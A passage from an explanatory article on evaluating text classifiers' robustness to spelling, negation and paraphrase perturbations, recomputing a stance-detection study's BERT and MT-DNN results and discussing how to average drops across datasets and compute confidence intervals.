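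The paper also gives a Resilience_rel for each attack, but these figures do not follow from the printed formula. With only one attack, the correctness ratio appears once above the division line and once below it, so it cancels out. The result should simply be 1 minus the absolute drop. For BERT under the spelling attack, that is 1 − 0.0613, or 93.9%. The published figure is 96.4%, which is what results from multiplying the drop by 0.584 and not dividing by it again. The same multiplication reproduces the paper's other figures for spelling and paraphrase. Applying the printed formula to the paper's average scores instead gives:

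| Attack | BERT, published | BERT, recalculated | MT-DNN, published | MT-DNN, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 96.4% | 93.9% | 94.6% | 90.7% |
| Negation | 97.3% | 97.3% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Paraphrase | 99.2% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 96.9% |
| All three | 96.6% | 96.6% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

The overall figures of 96.6% and 92.7% are correct. Each should be the weighted average of the three figures above it, and the recalculated rows average to these values. The published rows average to 97.5% and 94.1% instead.

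BERT remains more robust than MT-DNN under each attack after the correction. However, the attack that harms MT-DNN most changes from negation in the published rows to spelling in the recalculated ones, as in the table of relative drops. The published method also makes a badly made attack set look harmless. If only a tenth of the items were correctly altered and a classifier lost 50 points, its Resilience_rel would be 95%.

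Rajendran and Trabelsi later used the resilience measure on seven stance datasets, with all correctness ratios set to 1, to test a training method that gives texts with the same stance similar internal representations. Average resilience rose from 95.7% with ordinary training to 98.7% with the best version of their method, while the clean F1 stayed about the same (68.9% and 68.5%). They attribute the measure to Thorne and colleagues, whose version does not include a clean score. Rajendran and Trabelsi's printed formula also omits the "1 −" needed to produce values near 98%. Resilience figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the same formula produced them. Fact-checking research has a similar problem. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) found that the field still lacks a common framework with standard models,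 metrics and limits on how much an attack may change.

### Training on less data

Schiller and colleagues retrained both classifiers on 10%, 30% and 70% of the stance training data to find out why MT-DNN lost more performance. They kept the full test sets and again averaged results over five seeds. The drops in the table below are 1 minus the published Resilience_rel, so they are weighted averages over the three attacks. The above-chance loss is again measured from the random-guessing average of 0.363.

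| Training data | BERT clean score | BERT drop (points) | BERT above-chance loss | MT-DNN clean score | MT-DNN drop (points) | MT-DNN above-chance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.490 | 1.6 | 13% | 0.586 | 3.1 | 14% |
| 30% | 0.556 | 2.4 | 12% | 0.632 | 5.4 | 20% |
| 70% | 0.603 | 3.1 | 13% | 0.662 | 6.9 | 23% |
| 100% | 0.618 | 3.4 | 13% | 0.670 | 7.3 | 24% |

The gap between the two drops narrows from 3.9 points with all the training data to 1.5 points with a tenth of it. Schiller and colleagues conclude that more training data directly reduces robustness.

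For BERT, this conclusion depends on how the loss is measured. With more data, its drop grows from 1.6 to 3.4 points, but its clean score also rises. The drop stays at about 13% of the clean score's margin over guessing. The evidence is stronger for MT-DNN, where that percentage rises from 14% to 24%. The figures for 10% of the data are the least certain, because BERT's clean score is then only about 13 points above guessing.

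The narrowing gap looks less favourable when measured by absolute drops. MT-DNN loses about twice as many points as BERT at every size, and the gap in points shrinks mainly because both models lose fewer points.

With more training data, the average score on altered text, calculated by subtracting the drop from the clean score, rose from 0.47 to 0.58 for BERT and from 0.55 to 0.60 for MT-DNN. A developer who wants the best performance under attack should therefore use all the data, even though the drop will be larger.

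The total amount of training data may explain much of the difference between the classifiers. A tenth of the joint data is about 9,900 items, which is the average size of the ten full training sets. MT-DNN with a tenth of the data was therefore trained on about as many stance items as the average BERT model with all of its data. Their losses are similar, at 3.1 and 3.4 points. This is only one comparison, and the two differ in their clean scores and in the GLUE training.

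### The explanation by dataset biases

Schiller and colleagues think that MT-DNN learned the biases of its training data too well. People who write or label items for a dataset have habits, and these can make certain words good predictors of a label. If "not" appears more often in comments labelled "against", a classifier can raise its score by connecting the word with that label. This shortcut fails when an attack adds "not" to a text in favour of the topic. A model trained on more data has more chances to learn such shortcuts.

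The training-size experiment gives this explanation some support. When the researchers used less training data, the gap between the classifiers narrowed, mostly because the negation attack did less harm to MT-DNN and partly because the paraphrase attack did too. Both attacks could plausibly disrupt a learned connection between words and labels. Schiller and colleagues doubt that classifiers learn a connection between typing errors and a stance from any dataset, so they attribute the spelling losses to the way BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces.

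The experiment also helps show whether GLUE or the joint training caused the larger losses. MT-DNN's losses fell when the researchers reduced only the stance data, so the stance data seems to have contributed. GLUE may have contributed too. It contains NLI tasks, and the negation attack came from a test of NLI systems, so MT-DNN could have learned to give "not" too much weight before it was trained on any stance data. Running the attacks on the two intermediate classifiers would have separated the effects more clearly.

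Counting the wrong answers by label would be a more direct test. If MT-DNN had connected "not" with opposition, the negation attack should have produced many more wrong "against" answers than wrong "for" answers. The paper reports only macro F1, which cannot show this. The prediction could easily fail, since the same phrase in the NLI test mostly produced wrong "neutral" answers instead of the expected "contradiction".

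Schiller and colleagues recommend training methods that identify biased items and give them less weight, so that a model can use all the data without learning the shortcuts. Prompted language models may avoid part of the problem because they do not need labelled stance data. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) altered 10%, 30% and 50% of the data in three stance datasets, including semeval2016t6. Classifiers that depended on labelled training data were more vulnerable than language models prompted to reason about the text. The paper's own system, which combines a language model with training on stance labels, was slightly less robust than the language models alone. Much like Schiller and colleagues, the paper attributes this vulnerability to training on labels, which teaches a model statistical patterns that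 altered texts can break.

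## How should drops be averaged across datasets?

A study that tests a classifier on several datasets gets a clean score and an attacked score for each one. Researchers usually reduce these pairs to a single relative drop in one of two ways:

- Ratio of averages: average the clean scores, average the attacked scores, and calculate one relative drop from the two averages.
- Average of ratios: calculate a relative drop for each dataset, then average those drops.

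Schiller and colleagues report the ratio of averages for their stance datasets, while Zhu and colleagues report averages of ratios in *PromptRobust*. The two can differ a lot. Suppose a classifier's score falls from 90 to 81 on one dataset and from 30 to 15 on another. The relative drops are 10% and 50%, so the average of ratios is 30%. But the average score falls from 60 to 48, so the ratio of averages is 20%.

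### Weighting by the clean score

The ratio of averages is itself an average of the relative drops, with each dataset weighted by its clean score. If c is a dataset's clean score, p its attacked score and r its relative drop, then the points lost are c − p = c × r. Adding up over the datasets gives:

(sum of c − sum of p) ÷ sum of c = sum of (c × r) ÷ sum of c

In the example, the weights are 90 ÷ 120 = 0.75 and 30 ÷ 120 = 0.25, so the weighted average of the relative drops is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%. The two methods agree if all the clean scores are equal or all the relative drops are equal. The ratio of averages is higher if datasets with higher clean scores tend to have larger relative drops.

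The weights come from each classifier's own clean scores, so two classifiers in the same study get different weights. This can produce odd results, as in this invented case:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average score | Ratio of averages | Average of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 50 → 46 (8%) | 80 → 44 (45%) | 65 → 45 | 30.8% | 26.5% |
| Classifier B | 80 → 72 (10%) | 40 → 20 (50%) | 60 → 46 | 23.3% | 30.0% |

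Classifier A has the smaller relative drop on both datasets but the larger ratio of averages, because most of its clean score comes from the dataset where the attack does more harm.

Statisticians faced this problem when they compared death rates across age groups. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), a history of the subject, credits Udny Yule with naming the "ratio of averages" and the "average of ratios" in 1934. Yule and, thirty years later, Evelyn Kitagawa pointed out that changing the weights turns one into the other. Kitagawa thought both were useful, but for different questions. A ratio of averages compares the total deaths that two sets of rates would produce in the same population, while an average of ratios compares the rates themselves, age group by age group. Yule warned that any single figure is of doubtful value if the ratios differ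 greatly between groups.

Computer scientists have argued more fiercely about averaging percentages. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) calls the practice "always wrong" and points out that no shopkeeper would average two discounts to price two items. Averaging percentages can also reverse a result. *Computing the Fewest-turn Map Directions based on the Connectivity of Natural Roads* (2010) gives ten invented pairs of route lengths for which the average of ratios is +50% but the ratio of averages is −7%.

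In *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, Smith (1988) explains when the objection holds. Smith compared computers by the time they take to run a set of programs. Users care about the total time, so Smith recommends adding up the times before dividing. The same argument applies to accuracy if a classifier will receive equally many texts from each source. Average accuracy is then the share of all texts labelled correctly, and the ratio of averages is the share of those correct answers lost to the attack. The argument is weaker for the stance datasets, because an average of ten macro F1 scores isn't a share of texts. It is too strong to call the average of ratios "always wrong" there, since it fairly describes how much a classifier typically loses on a dataset.

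### The stance results by dataset

The appendix to the stance study gives macro F1 for every dataset, so we can calculate both averages. Here, BERT means the ten models each trained on one dataset, and MT-DNN means the single model trained on all ten. A negative drop means that the score rose.

| Dataset | Clean, BERT | Clean, MT-DNN | Spelling, BERT | Spelling, MT-DNN | Negation, BERT | Negation, MT-DNN | Paraphrase, BERT | Paraphrase, MT-DNN |
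|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arc | 0.648 | 0.653 | 26.4% | 23.8% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| argmin | 0.617 | 0.617 | 4.9% | 12.5% | −0.6% | 5.5% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| fnc1 | 0.747 | 0.752 | 6.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 6.7% | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| iac1 | 0.317 | 0.380 | −10.3% | 12.8% | 3.5% | 9.8% | −9.8% | 3.0% |
| ibmcs | 0.535 | 0.777 | 6.9% | 17.5% | −0.3% | 12.0% | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| perspectrum | 0.801 | 0.837 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 2.0% | 10.5% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
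| scd | 0.570 | 0.654 | −3.3% | 3.0% | −4.6% | 9.8% | −0.6% | 3.4% |
| semeval2016t6 | 0.684 | 0.698 | 26.4% | 27.7% | 0.6% | 6.1% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| semeval2019t7 | 0.536 | 0.573 | 5.1% | 9.3% | 20.5% | 41.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| snopes | 0.727 | 0.753 | 5.0% | 5.3% | 18.3% | 21.7% | 3.1% | 6.5% |
| Ratio of averages | | | 9.9% | 13.9% | 4.3% | 12.3% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| Average of ratios | | | 8.4% | 13.7% | 4.3% | 12.6% | 1.9% | 4.6% |

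The choice between the two averages hardly affects MT-DNN. It matters more for BERT under the spelling and paraphrase attacks, mainly because of iac1, where BERT's score rose by about 10% under both attacks. The average of ratios gives that gain a tenth of the total weight, but the ratio of averages gives it only a twentieth because BERT's clean score on iac1 is low. Without iac1, BERT's average of ratios for spelling would be 10.5% instead of 8.4%.

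Both averages put BERT's drop under negation at 4.3%, but neither describes its results well, because no dataset has a drop between 4% and 18%. Two datasets, semeval2019t7 and snopes, account for about 91% of BERT's net loss in points. On the other eight, its average relative drop is 0.5%, and its score rose slightly on three of them. MT-DNN's losses are more spread out. The same two datasets account for about half of its loss, and its average drop on the other eight is 7.8%.

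Both of these datasets are about rumours. The added phrase, "false is not true and", contains words that people often use to deny a rumour, so the classifiers may have taken it for a denial. That would be different from a general weakness in handling negation. This explanation is uncertain, because the news dataset fnc1 also contains many disputed stories but BERT lost only 3.1% there.

*The Flaw of Averages* (2025) studied the same problem in 19 language model benchmarks, measuring how evenly a model's performance is spread across the parts of a benchmark. It found that benchmarks with uneven results are more likely to make a model look broadly competent when it isn't, and recommended reporting evenness alongside the average. With only ten datasets, the full table shows how uneven the results are better than another summary number would.

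### Datasets where BERT barely beats guessing

BERT scores 0.317 on the clean iac1 data, below the 0.337 that Schiller and colleagues report for random guessing. Spelling errors raise its score by 10%, to 0.349, which is just above guessing. This increase is not a sign of robustness, because BERT had no measurable skill on this dataset for an attack to reduce.

BERT is also less than 0.1 above the random baseline on ibmcs and scd. If all three datasets are left out, the ratios of averages become:

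| Attack | BERT, ten datasets | MT-DNN, ten datasets | BERT, seven datasets | MT-DNN, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 9.9% | 13.9% | 13.2% | 14.8% |
| Negation | 4.3% | 12.3% | 6.0% | 12.9% |
| Paraphrase | 2.8% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 5.2% |

The gap between the classifiers shrinks from 4.0 to 1.6 percentage points for spelling and halves for paraphrase, but for negation it shrinks only from 8.0 to 6.9 points. Much of BERT's apparent robustness to spelling errors and paraphrases therefore seems to come from datasets where its accuracy had little room to fall. This does not explain MT-DNN's greater weakness under negation.

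This recalculation was made after seeing the data, so it can suggest an explanation but not confirm one. The cut-off of 0.1 is arbitrary, and argmin only just passes it, with a BERT score 0.117 above guessing. Leaving out argmin as well gives 14.4% and 15.2% for spelling, 6.9% and 13.9% for negation, and 4.7% and 5.6% for paraphrase, so the pattern does not depend on that dataset.

A more serious objection is that the cut-off depends only on BERT's scores. MT-DNN scored 0.777 on ibmcs, well above guessing, so its 17.5% drop there under spelling errors was a real loss, which excluding ibmcs hides. The three excluded datasets also account for about three quarters of MT-DNN's lead on clean text, and without them its average lead falls from 5.1 points over ten datasets to 1.8 points over seven. The seven-dataset comparison is useful because the two classifiers start from similar scores, but we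 can learn little from it about the datasets where joint training helped most.

Measuring from chance level would still require excluding datasets. BERT's clean score on iac1 is below chance, so its above-chance retention there has no sensible value.

A low clean score also makes a ratio less reliable when the score varies between training runs. *Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis* (2011), a paper on mass spectrometry, shows that the average of many ratios has the same expected value as a single ratio, so averaging does not remove the bias from a noisy denominator. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the bias in p ÷ c is about 0.25% when the clean score varies by 5% of its value, and about 4% when it varies by 20%. For repeated runs on one dataset, it is safer to average the scores over the runs before dividing, as Schiller and colleagues did with their five runs.

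### Should large datasets count for more?

Apart from any weighting by clean score, both averages above count each dataset equally. The alternative is to pool all test items so that each counts equally. For accuracy, this is the same as weighting each dataset's score by its number of items. Macro F1 cannot be pooled exactly, because it is not an average over items and the stance datasets have different labels. Weighting the macro F1 scores by test-set size gives an approximation.

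Weighting datasets by size makes the result depend mainly on fnc1, which has 25,413 of the 43,944 test items (58%). The relative drops become 8.7% for BERT and 9.8% for MT-DNN under spelling errors, 4.0% and 9.1% under negation, and 4.9% and 5.4% under paraphrase. The two models have almost the same drops on fnc1 under spelling and paraphrase, so weighting by size nearly removes the difference between them for those two attacks, but the gap remains large for negation.

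Pooling makes sense if the test items are a fair sample of the texts that the classifier will receive. That is rarely true of a collection of research datasets, whose sizes depend on what was easy to gather and label. For example, the fnc1 dataset makes up 58% of the pooled items, but that share doesn't reflect how often stance detection involves comparing headlines with news articles in practice.

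Equal weights are no more realistic, but they stop one source from dominating. If the intended use is known, weights that match it are better than either. Smith recommends the same for computers, with each program weighted by its share of the expected workload. For a tool that classifies social media posts, for instance, each of the two social media datasets could get half the weight. The ratio of averages for spelling is then 17.0% for BERT and 19.4% for MT-DNN, compared with 9.9% and 13.9% over all ten datasets.

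### Medians, geometric means and ranks

The median reduces the influence of extreme datasets. BERT's median drop is 5.7% for spelling, 1.3% for negation and 3.4% for paraphrase, while MT-DNN's is 12.6%, 9.8% and 4.8% for the same attacks. BERT's median for negation correctly reflects that the model lost almost nothing on most datasets, but it hides the losses of about 20% on semeval2019t7 and snopes, which a user would most want to know about.

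The geometric mean multiplies the retention ratios, p ÷ c, and takes the nth root for n datasets. One minus the result is the average relative drop. Philip Fleming and John Wallace recommended the geometric mean for computer benchmarks in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986). The geometric mean of the ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means, so it doesn't matter whether researchers average or divide first. A halving on one dataset and a doubling on another cancel out, whereas the ordinary average of ratios would count them as a 50% loss and a 100% gain.

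Smith objects that a consistent answer can still be "consistently wrong". In an example taken from Fleming and Wallace, the geometric mean ranks a processor as the fastest even though it needs the most time for a mix of two programs. The geometric mean is also misleading when a value is close to zero. *When Agents Fail* (2026) notes that a single zero makes its whole index zero. Similarly, a classifier that scored zero under attack on one of ten datasets would have an average drop of 100%, even if the attack had no effect on the other nine.

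On the stance datasets, the geometric mean gives drops of 9.1% and 14.1% for spelling, 4.6% and 13.4% for negation, and 2.0% and 4.6% for paraphrase, with BERT first in each pair. These drops are close to the averages of ratios and can't be lower, because the geometric mean of retention ratios never exceeds their ordinary mean.

Some published re-rankings make the type of mean look more important than it is. Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, recalculated the leaderboard of SuperGLUE, a collection of English language tasks. Humans were third by the ordinary mean, behind the models DeBERTa and T5 + Meena, but first by the geometric and harmonic means. However, the published ordinary means cover eight tasks and the recalculated means cover ten, including two diagnostic tests. The scores in the paper give these results for humans and DeBERTa:

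| | Humans | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean, eight tasks | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| Geometric mean, eight tasks | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| Ordinary mean, ten tasks | 89.4 | 88.3 |
| Geometric mean, ten tasks | 88.7 | 87.6 |

The choice of datasets often matters more than the type of mean. DeBERTa leads humans by both means on eight tasks, but adding two more tasks puts humans ahead by both. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for work with long texts, likewise found that ordinary, geometric and harmonic means rank its 26 models almost identically.

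Ranking the classifiers on each dataset avoids averaging their scores. *What are the best systems?* (2022) recommends combining the rankings from each task into the overall order that agrees with them best, a method called Kemeny consensus. With two classifiers, this means counting the datasets on which each one ranks higher. MT-DNN has the larger relative drop on all ten datasets under negation, and on eight of ten under both spelling and paraphrase, the exceptions being arc and fnc1. The count is easy to understand and outliers can't distort it, but it gives the difference between 4.2% and 4.3% on semeval2019t7 the same weight as any other.

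### Mixed metrics and missing scores

The average of ratios has a clear advantage if the datasets use different metrics. Suppose accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.72 on a classification task and BLEU falls from 30 to 24 on a translation task. The relative drops are 10% and 20%, which average 15%. The ratio of averages is 19.7%, almost entirely because of BLEU, whose numbers are larger. If the researchers write BLEU as 0.30 and 0.24 instead, the ratio of averages becomes 12.7%, although the model has not changed.

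Dividing each drop by the original score before averaging removes the units, but the scoring rule can still affect the result, even within one metric. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests for language models, warns that rankings can depend on the scoring rules when an average combines tasks scored in different ways. Separate averages for classification and translation would be easier to interpret than one for both.

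Missing scores can also distort comparisons between models. *PromptRobust* has 13 datasets, but the models Vicuna and Llama 2 have results for only nine, because their output on the other four was meaningless. The published average drops are 69% for Vicuna over nine datasets and 8% for UL2, another language model, over thirteen. The missing datasets can't explain a difference this large, but they could explain a smaller one. For example, UL2 and GPT-4 both average 8% over all thirteen datasets, but on the nine that every model completed, UL2 averages 5% and GPT-4 still averages 8%. Comparisons should therefore use only datasets for which all the models have scores. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) proposes a way to combine rankings when some scores are missing, but when only a few are missing, it is simpler to report the shared datasets separately.

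### Averaging over attacks

An average over attacks depends on how strong the researchers made each one. With the three attacks weighted equally, BERT's average drop is 5.7% and MT-DNN's is 10.3%. The spelling attack makes four errors in a typical item. Eight errors would probably do more damage and raise both averages, even though the classifiers were the same.

The stronger attacks also dominate the total. Spelling accounts for 58% of the points BERT lost over the three attacks, but only 45% of those MT-DNN lost. The stance study's resilience measures weight by correctness ratios, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a correctly made attack can be mild or severe.

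Researchers in image recognition use a reference model to adjust for the strength of the damage to an image. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) tests classifiers on images with 15 kinds of damage, such as added noise, at five levels of severity. For each kind, it divides the classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network, and then averages the results over the 15 kinds. A second version does the same with each model's increase in error over clean images.

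The stance results can illustrate the second version, with BERT as the reference. MT-DNN lost between 1.5 and 3.1 times as many points as BERT, depending on the attack, and the three ratios average 2.1. The strength of an attack matters less in this version, because a stronger attack should increase both losses. But the method fails when the reference model loses almost nothing. Under negation, MT-DNN's loss on semeval2016t6 is nearly 11 times BERT's because BERT lost only 0.4 points, and on argmin the ratio is negative because BERT gained. The losses should therefore be averaged over all the datasets before dividing, and the ratio should be used only for attacks that clearly harm the reference model.

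It is usually better to report a separate drop for each attack than to average over attacks. A spelling error, an added tautology and a bad translation are different problems with different remedies, and three numbers fit easily in a table.

### What to print

The most useful thing to publish is a table of the clean score, attacked score and chance level for every dataset, classifier and attack. Readers can use it to calculate any average or run a statistical test. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test for comparing two classifiers over several datasets, and this test requires a result for each dataset.

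For the headline figure, the ratio of averages is a good default if all the datasets use the same metric. Readers can check it from two reported averages, and a dataset with a very low clean score has less influence on it than on the average of ratios. The average of ratios is better if the datasets use different metrics, or if the question is about the typical drop on a dataset. Researchers should decide in advance how far above chance a clean score must be for a dataset to be included, and apply the same rule to every classifier in the comparison. If they exclude any datasets, they should report the result with and without them.

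The paper should also give the formula behind each average. *PromptRobust* reports an average drop from word-level attacks of 39% in its introduction but 33% in its results. For TextBugger, an attack that introduces typing errors, it gives an overall average of 0.21, but the 13 dataset figures in the same table average 0.26. Some other weighting may explain the difference.

A single average would be much less misleading if it were reported with the largest drop on any dataset and the number of datasets on which the score fell. For BERT under negation, the average drop is 4.3%, the largest is 20.5% (on semeval2019t7), and the score fell on seven out of ten datasets.

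## How certain is a measured drop?

Researchers who repeated a robustness test would get a slightly different drop if they sampled other test items, drew other typos or paraphrases for the same items, or trained the classifier from another random seed, the number that sets its starting weights and the order of its training data. A drop of a few points means little unless it is large compared with this variation.

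*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Running several seeds on one test set measures only prediction noise. A small spread across seeds therefore doesn't show that the result would hold for new texts.

### Pairing the clean and attacked answers

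In an invented test of 1,000 items, a classifier gets 800 right on clean text. Under attack, 70 of those answers become wrong and 30 of the 200 wrong answers become right, which leaves 760 right. The absolute drop is 4 percentage points and the relative drop is 5%.

Each item has a clean answer and an attacked answer, and the two are closely related because an easy text usually stays easy after a typo. The uncertainty of the drop therefore depends on how many items changed. If L answers became wrong, G became right and n is the number of items, the standard error is:

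SE = √[((L + G)/n − ((L − G)/n)²) ÷ n]

The standard error here is √[(0.1 − 0.0016) ÷ 1,000] = 0.0099, or 0.99 points. A 95% interval is the drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from 2.1 to 5.9 points. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true drop in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test.

A common mistake is to treat the two scores as if they came from different sets of items. With c and p as the clean and attacked accuracies, the formula would then be:

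SE = √[(c(1 − c) + p(1 − p)) ÷ n]

This gives a standard error of 1.85 points and an interval from 0.4 to 7.6, nearly twice as wide. If the answers were unrelated, we would expect 192 of the 800 right answers to become wrong and 152 of the 200 wrong ones to become right. With those numbers, the paired formula gives the same wide interval.

| Became wrong | Became right | Total changed | Drop (points) | 95% interval |
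|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 4 | 2.8 to 5.2 |
| 70 | 30 | 100 | 4 | 2.1 to 5.9 |
| 140 | 100 | 240 | 4 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| 192 | 152 | 344 | 4 | 0.4 to 7.6 |

McNemar's test is a related check that uses only the changed answers. If the attack had no overall effect, the 100 changes should split about evenly between the two directions. A split at least as uneven as 70 to 30 would then happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

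Whether a drop is distinguishable from zero can depend on whether the analysis pairs the scores. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed apostrophes and accents from French texts or added typing errors, then tested six language models on 3,360 items. With the heavier version of these edits, Qwen3-8B fell from 73.96% to 72.17%, a drop of 1.79 points with a published paired interval of 1.05 to 2.53. Treating the scores as independent would widen the interval to −0.3 to 3.9 points, which includes zero.

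Leaving out unreadable answers can break the pairing, because the two scores then cover different items. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) compares two fact-checking models on a dataset of 750 claims. The first scored 95.31% and the second 93.20%, a gap of 2.11 points, but the first model gave readable answers to only 469 claims. On those 469, the gap was 1.07 points, with an interval that included zero. When unreadable answers were counted as errors, the second model led by 33.6 points. The same problem arises in a robustness test if an attack makes a language model refuse or answer in the wrong format.

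### The interval for a relative drop

The relative drop divides by the clean score, which is itself uncertain. To allow for this, let R = p ÷ c, which is 0.95 in the example. For each item, subtract R × (clean result) from the attacked result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Then:

SE of the relative drop = √[(average of the squared differences) ÷ n] ÷ c

The 730 items that were right both times each have a difference of 0.05. The 70 that became wrong have −0.95, the 30 that became right have 1, and the 170 that stayed wrong have 0. The average square is 0.095, so the standard error is √(0.095 ÷ 1,000) ÷ 0.8 = 0.0122, or 1.22 percentage points. The relative drop is therefore 5% plus or minus 2.4 percentage points, or 2.6% to 7.4%.

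Dividing the ends of the absolute interval by 0.8 gives almost the same result here, but this shortcut becomes less accurate as the drop grows. If accuracy fell from 80% to 40%, with 420 answers becoming wrong and 20 becoming right, the relative drop would be 50%, plus or minus 3.6% by the formula and 4.1% by the shortcut.

### The bootstrap for macro F1

Neither formula works for macro F1, which is not an average over items. The bootstrap is a general method that works for almost any score:

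1. Draw 1,000 items at random from the 1,000 in the test set, putting each one back after drawing it. Some items will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep each item's clean and attacked answers together.
3. Calculate the clean score, the attacked score and the drop on this new sample.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the drops.

The same samples give an interval for the relative drop if step 3 also divides by the clean score. *Semantics or Structure?* (2026), a study of forecasting models, uses the bootstrap this way for the relative change in average error. For an average over several datasets, researchers can resample the items within each dataset and recalculate the average each time.

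*From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) applies the paired bootstrap to macro F1 to compare two classification methods on the same text, rather than one method on clean and altered text. On one dataset of legal contract clauses, the gain was 1.2 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.2. The paper reports that a separate run of the same models changed scores by up to 1.8 points, which is more than five of its six reported gains. Resampling the items of a single run cannot measure how much the comparison would change in another run.

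A test can have far fewer independent texts than items, because several questions may share a passage or several paraphrases may come from one original. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases, and Yu and colleagues resample whole groups of items that share a source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that this bootstrap underestimates the uncertainty when there are few groups. It also cites evidence that intervals based on the normal distribution, like the two formulas above, are unreliable for tests with a few hundred items or fewer.

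### New typos and new training runs

A program usually draws typos at random, separately for each item, so the differences between items already include this randomness and the paired interval covers it. Making several misspelt copies of each item and averaging the results narrows the interval, but only up to a point, because the items themselves still vary. Suppose half of the variation in the example came from the choice of typos. Five copies per item would reduce the margin from 1.9 to 1.5 points, and more copies could not bring it below 1.4.

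Researchers often fix the random seed of the typo program, as in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), so that others can recreate the same errors. But fixing the seed doesn't show how large the drop would have been with different typos.

The training seed affects the results on every test item at once, so an interval from one trained classifier describes only that classifier, however many items the test has. To learn about the training method, researchers need to train several classifiers with different seeds and calculate the drop for each. If five seeds gave drops of 3.1, 4.6, 3.8, 5.2 and 3.3 points, the average would be 4.0, with a 95% interval of about 2.9 to 5.1. That interval covers variation between training runs when the test items stay the same. To cover variation in the test items as well, researchers need to resample both seeds and items.

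Prompted language models need no training run, but many choose their answers partly at random. Wang finds that this randomness usually adds more noise to paired comparisons of models than the choice of questions does, so averaging several answers per question can reduce the noise a lot. Running the clean test twice shows how many answers change without an attack. If 60 of 1,000 answers change between two clean runs and 100 change under attack, many of those 100 changes probably have nothing to do with the attack.

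### Changes in both directions

In the invented example, 100 answers changed, but the net drop was only 40. Qwen3-8B dropped 1.79 points on the French texts because 3.42% of its answers became wrong while 1.64% became right. Another 0.8% changed from one wrong answer to another.

Ackerman and colleagues report both kinds of result using Cohen's h, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The directional version averages the signed values, so gains and losses cancel, while the undirected version averages the absolute values. For the invented example, the directional average would be −0.04 and the undirected average 0.10.

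The task in the SIGA dataset is to decide whether a short statement is abusive towards a social group. Granite-Chat, a model from IBM, scored 0.71 on the original statements and 0.67 on the altered ones. Its directional result was −0.04, which is "very small" by the usual labels, but its undirected result was 0.18, which is "medium". A moderation team that looked only at the average would miss how often rewording a statement changed the decision.

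The 0.18 doesn't mean that 18% of answers changed, because Cohen's h stretches differences near 0 and 1. Each SIGA statement has about nine altered versions. If a model answered the original correctly and got one of nine altered versions wrong, the result for that statement would be 0.22, although only 11% of the answers changed.

Ackerman and colleagues also mark results whose 95% interval excludes zero. The mark is informative for the directional version but much less so for the undirected one, which averages absolute values. That average is above zero whenever any answer changes, so the mark is weak evidence that the attack did harm.

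### The uncertainty in the stance study

In the stance study by Schiller and colleagues, BERT's average macro F1 fell by 0.0169 under the paraphrase attack. The journal version gives BERT's clean average as 0.6181 ± 0.0158. The ± 0.0158 is not a margin of error for the drop, so comparing it with 0.0169 does not show that the drop is barely larger than the noise.

The paper describes the reported spread as a standard deviation over all datasets and five seeds. But it is too small to include the differences between datasets, because BERT's ten clean scores range from 0.32 to 0.80 and have a standard deviation of about 0.14. It must therefore describe variation between seeds. If it is the standard deviation of the five overall averages, the standard error of their mean is about 0.007. If it is the typical standard deviation between seeds on a single dataset, the standard error is nearer 0.002,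 provided that the seeds' effects on different datasets are unrelated.

Either way, the figure concerns only the clean score. If Schiller and colleagues tested the same trained models on both the clean and attacked sets, a lucky seed would tend to raise both scores, so its effect would partly cancel out in the drop. To know how much, we would need the drop for each seed, which the paper doesn't report.

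The published scores allow a rougher check that treats the ten datasets as a sample of possible stance datasets. The 95% interval for BERT's drop under paraphrasing then runs from almost exactly 0 to 3.4 points, so the evidence that paraphrasing lowers BERT's score on a typical dataset is weak.

The main finding, that MT-DNN loses more than BERT, is on firmer ground. Subtracting BERT's drop from MT-DNN's on each dataset gives these averages:

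| Attack | Extra points lost by MT-DNN | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 5.6 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| Spelling | 3.1 | 0.6 to 5.7 |
| Paraphrase | 1.5 | 0.4 to 2.5 |

These intervals are approximate because the ten datasets are a small, non-random sample. MT-DNN was also trained jointly, so one unusual run could affect the results on every dataset.

Resampling individual test items would give narrower but possibly misleading intervals. The argmin test set has 2,726 items on only two topics, and the 964 test items in scd are all about one topic. An item-level interval would show how the drop might vary with other comments on those topics, but not with other topics.

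### What papers from 2026 report

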